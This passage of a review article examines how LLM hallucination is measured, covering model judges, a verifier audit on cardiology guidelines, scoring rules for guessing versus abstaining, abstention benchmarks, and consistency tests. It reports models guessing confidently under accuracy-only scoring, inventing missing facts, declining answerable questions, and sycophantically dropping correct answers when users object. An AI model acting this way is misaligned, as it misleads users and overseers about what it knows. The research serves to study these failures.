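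Song and colleagues acknowledge that VeriScore favours longer outputs. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 56.0 and a later one 43.5, a drop they attribute to the later version's shorter answers (about 9 sentences instead of 16). They also cite Min and colleagues' finding that claims near the end of a long answer are less accurate than those near the beginning.

### Several judges and an all-or-nothing mark

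*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), from Google, gives the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that needs a long answer, such as a summary. The answer must keep to the document, so the test measures faithfulness and needs no search for evidence. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the benchmark has 1,719 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and finance, and half of them are private.

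The judges first disqualify answers that don't fulfil the request, which stops a model from scoring well with a few safe sentences. They then accept an answer only if the document supports all of it. Answers A and B would both fail this test. This strict standard suits a lawyer who needs a reliable summary, but long answers are less likely to pass. If each claim independently had a 98% chance of being supported, an answer with 40 claims would pass only about 45% of the time.

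The first version used three judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and combined their verdicts so that no single model's bias would determine the score. This should help if a judge favours answers from its own developer, but it can't correct mistakes that all the judges share. For the second version, Cheng and colleagues kept the prompts but updated the judges after testing candidate judges on 320 private examples. About 80% of these examples had the same correct verdict, so a judge could be right that often by always giving that verdict. To expose such judges, Cheng and colleagues also report the F1 score for each verdict separately.

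### Can a model replace human checkers?

Jerry Wei and colleagues claim that SAFE outperforms human annotators. Song and colleagues object that the evidence for this comes only from FActScore's biographies, although SAFE grades answers on 38 topics. Biographies suit the method unusually well because they consist mostly of names, dates and other simple facts.

The human labels used to judge SAFE were also imperfect. Min and colleagues' annotators were freelancers who checked claims against English Wikipedia, whereas SAFE could search the whole web, which may explain some of its apparent advantage. When two freelancers labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on which chatbot wrote the biographies, and three of the 30 labels that Min and colleagues re-examined were wrong. Doing better than these annotators is useful because human labelling costs about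 $4 per biography, but it doesn't make SAFE as reliable as an expert.

Min and colleagues tested automatic judges by comparing the FActScores they produced with those based on human labels:

| Who judged the claims | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT from memory | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
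| LLaMA 7B with passages and a word-probability test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| Random verdicts | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Checking claims from memory worked badly. ChatGPT overrated the accuracy of InstructGPT's biographies by about 40 points and of its own by about 32. Qi and colleagues call this problem circular verification, because a model that has learned a falsehood may also approve it when checking. Giving the model Wikipedia passages to check against helped a great deal.

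The paper's abstract gives an error of less than 2%, but achieving this requires the right judge for each chatbot: LLaMA for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and ChatGPT for PerplexityAI. Someone testing a new model has no human labels with which to make that choice, so Min and colleagues advise running both. The figure is also for the average score, which can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong. Random verdicts come within 7.5 points of InstructGPT's true score because that score is close to 50%. ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately than LLaMA, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims. LLaMA made mistakes in both directions, and they largely cancelled out in the average.

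Rahman and colleagues report that model judges often agree closely with people, but that their verdicts can change with the wording of the prompt and may be biased. They still regard human evaluation as the gold standard, though they note that it is slow and expensive and that human judges also disagree. Agreement also depends on the task. In a check by Song and colleagues, three annotators compared 50 claims with search results and all agreed on 82% of them, which suggests that whether the results support a claim is reasonably clear when everyone sees the same evidence.

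### An audit of 606 rejected claims

Most evaluations treat the verifier's verdicts as correct. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, checked whether they were. They had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about four European heart guidelines from memory. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, split the answers into claims and compared each with five passages retrieved from the guidelines. They tried four ways of retrieving passages and ran each three times. The verifier judged that the guidelines contradicted 606 claims, and the team then reviewed all 606 by hand:

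| What the audit found | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination: the claim contradicts the guidelines | 284 | 47% |
| Verifier error: the claim is consistent with the guidelines | 235 | 39% |
| Correct according to another source, and not directly contradicted | 50 | 8% |
| Follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Fewer than half of the 606 rejected claims were true hallucinations. Many were repeats, because the same claim could come up in several runs and under several retrieval methods. After grouping the repeats, Masimov and colleagues had 160 distinct claims, of which 59 were true hallucinations and 75 were verifier errors.

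A doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims, without seeing the models' verdicts, to find errors the verifier had missed. Five claims were wrong, including one that gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. The sample deliberately included claims that a second model had disputed. After correcting for this, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. That is about 450 of the 14,274 accepted claims, so the verifier may well have missed more errors than it caught.

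These figures partly reflect how few errors GPT-5.4 made. The verifier wrongly rejected fewer than 2% of the correct claims, but most claims were correct, so even that low rate produced many false alarms relative to the number of real errors. The same verifier would probably do better on a model that made more mistakes, so the 47% can't be applied to other systems.

The verifier's estimate of the overall error rate may also be close to the true rate. It rejected 606 of 14,880 claims, or 4.1%. Adding the 284 errors it caught to the estimated 450 it missed gives about 4.9%, though the estimate of missed errors is uncertain enough that the true rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 8.4%. As with LLaMA's verdicts on the biographies, the correct claims it rejected partly offset the errors it missed. Such a checker may be adequate for estimating how often a model errs, but it is unsafe for deciding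 which sentences to delete.

Masimov and colleagues' system then rewrote the rejected claims. They conclude that it reduced hallucinated content by roughly a factor of ten, but this compares 284 claims with 32 answers that contained a genuine error. Those 32 answers contained 49 genuine errors, so the reduction in claims was closer to a factor of six, and neither count includes errors the verifier missed. The rewriting itself introduced 17 of the 49 errors, in some cases because the verifier had rejected a correct claim and the rewriter changed it.

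A stronger judge helped only partly. Given the same passages, GPT-5.4 also rejected 82% of the true hallucinations, but it rejected 48% of the claims that the audit had classed as verifier errors too. The two models agreed on 74% of a sample of 906 verdicts, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.505). Two-thirds of the sample were rejected claims, which are the difficult cases, so the models probably agree more often on ordinary claims. Disagreement between the models was still a useful sign of error. Among accepted claims, the doctor found errors in 3 of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed and in 2 of the 89 that it didn't.

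Results also varied between runs. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 known hallucinations, depending on the retrieval method, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Some of this variation may come from differences in the answers, not just the verdicts. Among its other limits, the audit relied on one doctor and one company's models. When both models reject a claim that the auditors consider correct, it would take a second doctor to rule out a mistake by the auditors.

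### Word overlap and entailment

Before language models could act as judges, researchers often compared an answer with a reference text. Overlap metrics such as ROUGE count the words and phrases shared by the two. If the reference is "Google was founded in 1998", the false answer "Google was founded in 2001" shares four of its five words, while the true answer "The search company dates from 1998" shares only one. Qi and colleagues report that such metrics correlate weakly with human judgments of hallucination. Rahman and colleagues make the same criticism of newer metrics, such as BERTScore, that compare meanings instead of words, because a false sentence can be very close in meaning to a true one. Some researchers still use overlap to label answers right or wrong when they test error detectors.

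Entailment models are closer to what a fact-checker needs because they classify whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Off-the-shelf versions did poorly on summaries, according to Qi and colleagues, so researchers trained them on paraphrases as examples of agreement and on sentences with swapped words as examples of error. Rahman and colleagues note two remaining problems. Ordinary language rarely meets a strict standard of implication, and the verdict depends on the quality of the evidence supplied. Still, they cite research in which a small entailment model, trained on carefully made artificial data, outperformed large language models at evaluation in a specialist field.

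Qi and colleagues compared four automatic evaluators on four news summaries. WeCheck is a trained classifier that draws on entailment data, and the other three used GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Summary | Faithful to the article? | True? | WeCheck | SelfCheckGPT | HaluEval | FacTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A footballer's vote for an award | Yes | Yes | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| A rugby coach's name, wrong in the article too | Yes | No | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
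| An injured chameleon in a Cardiff park, with the city added | No | Yes | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| A robbery, with the wrong town added | No | No | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

HaluEval's prompt accepted all four summaries. WeCheck's verdicts matched the truth every time, which surprised Qi and colleagues, but with only four cases this could be luck. FacTool, which searches the web, rejected the one summary that was both faithful and true, but it was not designed for summaries. The examples are too few to rank the evaluators, but they illustrate how a tool built for one purpose can give unpredictable results when used for another.

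Neither survey identifies a metric that works across all tasks. Qi and colleagues found that about half of the evaluators they reviewed came with their own dataset, and that datasets often suit one method, which makes good results hard to generalise. A single metric can also rank models differently on different tasks. In Song and colleagues' tests of 16 models, GPT-4o had the best average VeriScore. It scored 56.7 on biographies, compared with 30.0 for the small open model Mistral 7B. But on prompts from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the same version of Mistral 7B scored 54.8 and GPT-4o scored 51.5.

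## How scoring treats guesses and "I don't know"

Adding a claim that is probably false can raise a model's expected F1@K score. Plain accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, encourages guessing even more. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so any guess that has a chance of being right raises the expected score.

Suppose that two models take the same test of 100 questions. Model A answers all of them, while model B declines 40.

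| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55% | 10 | −80 |
| Model B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 40 | 20 |

Model A scores higher on accuracy, although it gives more than four times as many wrong answers as model B. The two models tie if the scoring deducts one-seventh of a point for each error, and B scores higher if the penalty is any larger.

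Whether a model should answer a particular question depends on the penalty, L, and on its chance of being right, p. Answering gains 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is p − (1 − p)L. Declining scores 0. Answering therefore pays only if

p > t, where t = L / (1 + L)

With no penalty, the threshold t is zero and a model should always guess. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. In the example, B could match A's results by guessing on the 40 questions it declined and getting 5 right, a success rate of 12.5%, which is the threshold for a penalty of one-seventh.

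A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit for declining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and an error earns nothing, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

The rule helps only a model that can accurately estimate its chances of being right. Suppose a model estimates an 80% chance of being right on each of a group of questions, but gets only 60% of them right. With a penalty of 3, it will answer them all and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

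### Ten benchmarks and an open rubric

The theorems described earlier explain why a pretrained model makes errors. To explain why errors survive later training, Kalai and colleagues look at the tests developers use to compare models. In June 2025 they examined the ten benchmarks used across four prominent leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions.

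The exception was WildBench, in which a language model scores replies to real user requests out of ten. Even there, an admission of ignorance may score lower than a falsehood, because under the scoring instructions a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration, but Kalai and colleagues object that calibration doesn't measure hallucination, since a model that answers every question wrong with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

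They conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They want those benchmarks to use an "open rubric", which includes the scoring rule with each question. A prompt might state that a correct answer earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If there is no penalty, the prompt tells the model to make its best guess.

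Kalai and colleagues tested the effect on SimpleQA with four models in February 2026. They wanted to know which scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. In this safeguard, the model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it says "I don't know". The table gives the average score per question without and with the safeguard:

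| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty (accuracy) | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

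The safeguard lowers ordinary accuracy for all four models but raises every other score in the table. A developer who cares about accuracy would therefore leave it out.

However, the safeguard also helps when the penalty is 1 and the prompt doesn't mention it, so the penalty alone is enough to reverse the incentive. Stating the rule also helps because models adjust to it. Without the safeguard, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the prompt stated the penalty.

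The small gains in the column with a stated rule and no penalty don't show that checking for consistency improves accuracy. Abstaining is pointless without a penalty, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the consistency check there with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers.

The models adjusted too little when the penalties for wrong answers were higher. All four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 unless they used the safeguard, so without it each would have scored better by declining every question.

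Kalai and colleagues admit that their experiment isn't a fair comparison of the models, because they used default settings and did not equalise costs. They also admit that ordinary prompts are more realistic than open rubrics, since users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that grading answers as correct, incorrect or abstained has no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1998".

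The experiment also doesn't show how developers respond to the incentives it measures. No model in it was trained on open-rubric questions. A model trained that way might learn to be careful only when a prompt mentions a penalty, and keep guessing in ordinary conversation.

### Three reasons to decline

The threshold rule covers cases where a model may not know the answer, but there are other reasons to abstain. In *Know Your Limits*, Wen and colleagues sort the reasons by whether they lie in the question, the model or human values. A question may be impossible to answer as asked, because it is ambiguous or nobody knows the answer. It may have an answer that the model doesn't know. Or the model may know the answer but ought to withhold it, for example because it would help someone hurt people.

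The reason for declining matters for scoring. If a question has no answer, every guess is wrong, so the threshold rule recommends declining however small the penalty, though recognising such a question is difficult. If the question has an answer that the model doesn't know, a guess may be right, so the size of the penalty matters. Safety refusals don't depend on the chance of being right, and a model may need to refuse even when it is certain of the answer.

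A single refusal rate that mixes these cases is hard to interpret. Of the two largest recent tests of abstention, AbstentionBench mainly covers faults in the question, while AA-Omniscience covers gaps in the model's knowledge.

### AbstentionBench: questions without an answer

A user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The right response is to ask what the dog weighs. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected more than 35,000 questions that call for a response of this kind, along with ordinary questions that a model should answer. They reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept the suitable ones and modified three more, for a total of 20. The questions fall into six groups:

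- the answer is unknown to anyone
- the question rests on a false premise
- the answer has changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the background lacks a necessary detail, as with the dog
- the user's intention is unclear

The three modified datasets contain standard mathematics and science problems with everything before the final question deleted. A problem about a shopkeeper's stock might be reduced to "How many apples are left?" Nobody can answer this, but it looks like a school test question.

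A model judge classifies each response as an abstention or not. Asking for clarification, pointing out a false premise and answering only part of the question also count as abstentions. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstains.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models did no better. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters had about the same average recall as the version with 8 billion. On short factual questions, by contrast, larger models generally give more correct answers.

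Training models to reason at length before answering can make them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared a version of DeepSeek R1 with Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was built on, and s1.1 with its base, Qwen 2.5 32B. After the reasoning training, abstention was 24% worse on average, and it fell even in mathematics and science, where accuracy had improved. When a problem lacked necessary information, the reasoning models often invented it and then solved the problem. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

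One explanation is that this training usually rewards correct final answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared checkpoints of the model Tülu 3 from successive stages of training. Abstention dropped after the stage that checked answers automatically and rewarded correct ones. Kalai and colleagues find the same incentive in benchmarks. If every training problem has a solution, training never rewards a model for saying that a problem has none.

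It is less clear whether these models fail to notice the problem or fail to mention it. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty, but they also found that the models' written reasoning often expressed doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain. In the honesty survey's terms, this would be a failure of self-expression more than of self-knowledge. But the written doubts alone are weak evidence. Developers trained s1.1 to interrupt itself with "Wait" and criticise its own work, so it also expresses doubt about problems it can solve. Counting the reasoning as part of the response produced more false alarms.

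Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, with little loss of precision, when a system prompt (a standing instruction from whoever sets up the model) described the situations in which they should abstain. This supports the idea behind open rubrics, that models can adjust when told what is wanted. But Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that an instruction can solve the underlying problem, and their doubt applies equally to a penalty stated in the prompt.

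The comparison of reasoning models rests on only two pairs, and tests with OpenAI's o1 at different levels of reasoning effort gave mixed results. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the 24% figure is weak evidence about reasoning models in late 2026.

### AA-Omniscience: questions the model may not know

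*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge. The paper comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. For example, models must name the Privy Council case decided in 2020 that addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised the questions using authoritative sources, so the test may favour OpenAI's models.

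The models answer without web access. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much an error costs, so it is only partly an open rubric. A model judge sorts the responses into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstained (a). Two scores follow:

Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

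The index is the score with a penalty of 1, on a scale from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did *not* get right, which also include those it declined or answered partially. A rate of 4% therefore doesn't mean that 4% of a model's answers are false.

The two scores can rank models in very different orders. Here are models A and B from the earlier example, with two others:

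| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 55 | 45 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| Model B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 20% |
| Model C | 2 | 3 | 95 | −1 | 3% |
| Model D | 90 | 10 | 0 | 80 | 100% |

Model C has the lowest hallucination rate and the worst index because it hardly ever answers. Model D makes as many errors as B but never declines, so all its failures count as hallucinations. It ties for the highest hallucination rate even though it has the best index.

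Real models differ in similar ways. When the test came out in November 2025, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and Claude 4.5 Haiku 16%. But GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Haiku's was 26%, so Haiku had the higher index. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with an index of 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by declining every question.

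Scores rose quickly over the next ten months. In early September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page with 44, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. A model with about a billion parameters is unlikely to know many answers to expert questions, so it probably got this rate the same way as model C.

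In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and published version 1.1. Three different models lead on the three measures, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index, Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy and Google's Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate. The formulas make it possible to calculate roughly how each model got its score:

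| Model | Index | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 11% | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | about 69% | 68% | about 22% | about 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 46 or less | 4% | less than half | about 2% | about half or more |

Fable answers the most questions correctly, but it guesses on most of the questions it can't answer. Per hundred questions, Carbon gives about 9 fewer correct answers than Fable and about 17 fewer wrong ones. Argon is so cautious that it gives a full and correct answer to fewer than half of the questions.

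Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the scores. Artificial Analysis has published a tenth of the original questions and kept the rest private. Across the 86 models tested at the launch of version 1.1, the average scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points.

### Declining too often

A model that refuses questions it could answer is safe but not very useful. This fault lowers accuracy but doesn't show up in the hallucination rate. The index partly reflects it, because each unnecessary refusal forfeits the point that a right answer would have earned.

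Whether a model should answer or say "I don't know" depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with a 60% chance of being right should answer if an error loses 1 point, but decline if it loses 3. A tester can check whether a model is too cautious by making it answer the questions it declined and counting how many it gets right.

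Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini declined most SimpleQA questions under ordinary instructions, but only 1.5% when prompted to make its best guess. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points, to 21.8%, and its wrong answers by 55.9 points, to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the additional answers were correct, so declining these questions was, on average, the better choice under any penalty above about a tenth of a point per wrong answer. Guessing also moved GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini, whose accuracy was 20.2%, which suggests that o4-mini's original lead came from more guessing rather than greater knowledge.

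The consistency check suppressed more correct answers. The results imply that it removed about 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones per hundred questions for Gemini 3 Pro, so about a third of the answers it suppressed were right, compared with about a fifth for GPT-5. The check raises the score when a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, but with a penalty below about half a point, Gemini would have scored higher without it.

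Kirichenko and colleagues checked for excessive caution by measuring precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high, but a test with many unanswerable questions inflates it. Suppose a model abstains on 60% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones. If half of all questions are unanswerable, 92% of its abstentions are appropriate. If only one question in twenty is unanswerable, as may be closer to ordinary use, the figure drops to 39%, so most of its abstentions are on answerable questions.

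### Who should set the penalty

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. For the lift, overstating the limit is worse than understating it. They note that OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking fits any penalty greater than zero, and so any threshold.

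In practice, benchmark designers choose the penalty. Jackson and colleagues chose 1, as Anthropic did in a "net score" it reported for Claude Opus 4.6. They accept that this may be too harsh and suggest 0.5 as an alternative. The choice can change which model ranks first. In the latest results, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 would be about level with a penalty of 0.5, at 56 and 57 points, and Fable would lead clearly with a smaller one.

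A combined score can also hide a penalty for correct answers. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its overall Intelligence Index, which is progress compared with the leaderboards of mid-2025. According to the machine-learning writer Raschka, accuracy counts for 10% of that index and the "non-hallucination rate" for 5%. But the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, so it can rise when the model gets more right. Suppose a model gets 68 questions right and 22 wrong and declines 10. If it then answers one of those 10 correctly, it gains 0.10 points for accuracy but loses 0.11 for hallucination, so its overall score falls slightly.

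In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala proposes a confidence target that changes with the context. The people who bear the consequences of an error, or a company that deploys a model on their behalf, would then choose the target. A hospital could require 99% confidence, which corresponds to a penalty of 99 for a wrong answer, while someone preparing for a pub quiz might want every guess. Most users will never set a target, though, so developers still have to choose a default.

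Benchmark designers can avoid choosing a single penalty for wrong answers by testing models at several, as Kalai and colleagues did. They can at least publish the shares of right, wrong and declined answers so that readers can apply their own penalty. Applying a new penalty to published results works less well if the model would have behaved differently under it, which is the best argument for stating the penalty in the prompt.

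## Consistency across rephrasing, time and conversation

Most of the scores described so far are based on one answer to each question. In ordinary use, people ask the same question on different days and in different words, and they argue with the reply. A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a model that answered correctly once would still do so under these conditions.

Suppose that two models each score 80% on 100 questions. A steady model is right on the same 80 questions every time and wrong on the same 20. An erratic model has an 80% chance of being right on any question, each time someone asks it. One run can't distinguish between them, but five runs can. The table adds a model that always gives the same wrong answers:

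| | Steady | Erratic | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Right in all five runs | 80% | 33% | 0% |
| Right in at least one of five runs | 80% | over 99.9% | 0% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 | 1 |

### Measures of consistency

Researchers write the chance of succeeding in all of k runs as pass^k. If every run has the same independent chance of success, p, then pass^k is p to the power k, which is 33% for the erratic model. The more lenient pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k runs. Kim and colleagues' rephrasing test is lenient in the same way.

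Real models fall between the two extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an older result for GPT-4o on customer-service tasks. The model succeeded in 61% of single attempts, but it solved only 25% of tasks in all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

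Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs end the same way. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compute it as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed.

The obvious measure of consistency across rephrasing is how often a model gives the same answer to different wordings of a question. Rabanser and colleagues use a looser measure, accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Of 100 tasks, a model that solved only tasks 1 to 50 in the original wording and only tasks 51 to 100 in the new wording would get a perfect score, even though the outcome changed on every task.

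When a user challenges an answer, the model may abandon a correct answer or correct a wrong one, and the rate of each matters. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls the first regressive sycophancy and the second progressive sycophancy.

The surveys treat consistency differently. Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues count some contradictions in a model's own output as hallucinations. Shorinwa and colleagues use agreement between repeated answers to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. Ji and colleagues' source-based categories do not cover consistency. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a broader survey, treats consistency as one dimension of reliability, alongside robustness, predictability and safety.

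### Consistent errors

If a model gives two incompatible answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, but answers that agree can also be wrong. A model that always gives 6 as the seventh decimal digit of the square root of two, when the correct digit is 5, is perfectly consistent, and asking it again won't expose the mistake. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time, but one makes errors independently each time it is asked, while the other always gets the same questions wrong. Asking five times and taking the majority answer would raise the first model's accuracy to 94% and leave the second's at 80%. This is a good reason to treat consistency as part of reliability rather than truthfulness.

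A high accuracy score can also hide consistent errors. Mesut Cicek and colleagues at Washington State University took 719 hypotheses from business research and asked ChatGPT ten times whether the research supported each one. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*, accuracy in 2025 was 80%, and ChatGPT was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses. If each answer had independently had an 80% chance of being right, that figure would have been about 11%, so ChatGPT's errors were mostly repeated on the same hypotheses.

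However, it recognised only 16.4% of the false hypotheses. If these figures describe the same set of answers, at least 76% of the hypotheses must have been true. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least 76% without ever changing its answer. A developer who rewarded only consistency could end up with a similar program.

### Right 30 times out of 30

Repeated agreement can also overstate how robust a model's correct answer is. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the open model Qwen3 on 995 questions it had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Adding misleading material to the prompt reduced its accuracy to 33.8%. In the paper's example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but changed its answer when other speakers in the prompt agreed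 on Jacob Palis.

They suggest that a model will hold on to a fact better if it also knows related facts, such as other details of Viana's career. To test this, they collected 2,000 facts with about eight related questions each, and calculated a "neighbour-consistency" score:

NCB = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p₀ is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the corresponding rates for the m related questions. A model that always answers the main question correctly, and answers two related questions correctly 90% and 40% of the time, scores 0.6.

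Xu and colleagues then took only the facts that a model had answered with perfect consistency and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. Across four open models, misleading statements from simulated peers lowered accuracy by 11% to 19% in the high group and by 23% to 29% in the low group. The score therefore detects differences between facts that repeated questioning would rate as equally reliable.

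In the main experiment, Qwen3 still got 71% of its answers right in the low group, compared with 33.8% in the first test, so the interference in the first test was probably much harsher. The accuracy figures exclude refusals. The reasoning version of Qwen3 had the smallest drops but declined more of the low-scoring questions, so some of its apparent stability may come from abstaining.

The models were noticeably harder to mislead when one peer gave the correct answer. Asking a model to reconsider its answer also helped in nearly every setting, but asking it to reason step by step sometimes made things worse.

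### When the user objects

Without misleading material in the prompt, a request to reconsider can do harm, because the model may take it as a hint that the answer was wrong. Saadat and Nemzer, who work for the company TELUS Digital, gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. After each answer, they replied either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!", whether or not the answer was correct. The table counts correct answers lost and wrong answers corrected:

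| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?" | "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 lost, 7 corrected | 14 lost, 11 corrected |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 lost, 6 corrected | 30 lost, 11 corrected |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 lost, 10 corrected | 93 lost, 11 corrected |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 lost, 12 corrected | 14 lost, 18 corrected |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost equally accurate at first, but they responded differently when their answers were challenged. GPT-5.2 abandoned 54% of its correct answers when asked whether it was sure, and 23% when told it was wrong. Claude abandoned 7% when asked whether it was sure, and 71% when told it was wrong.

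Saadat and Nemzer also combine the results into a "robustness" score out of 100, which hides this pattern because it is the average of the accuracies before and after the challenge. GPT-5.2 scored 50 for "Are you sure?", but a model that answered half the questions correctly and never changed an answer would also score 50.

Some of the changes may also be random, since the experiment had no control in which the model answered again without a challenge. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) included such a control in about 760,000 replayed exchanges with eleven models. The models' ranking when the user asserted the opposite answer was almost unrelated to their ranking when the user only expressed doubt. This makes it more likely that the contrast between GPT-5.2 and Claude is real.

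How often models change their answers when challenged differs greatly between experiments. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a study by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed about 46% of their answers after being asked "Are you sure?". In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the same question changed only 4% to 11% of answers, while false counter-claims overturned 13% to 27.5% of initially correct judgments. The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports that eight models almost always kept to well-established facts under pressure, but gave way more often when the user's claim was harder to check.

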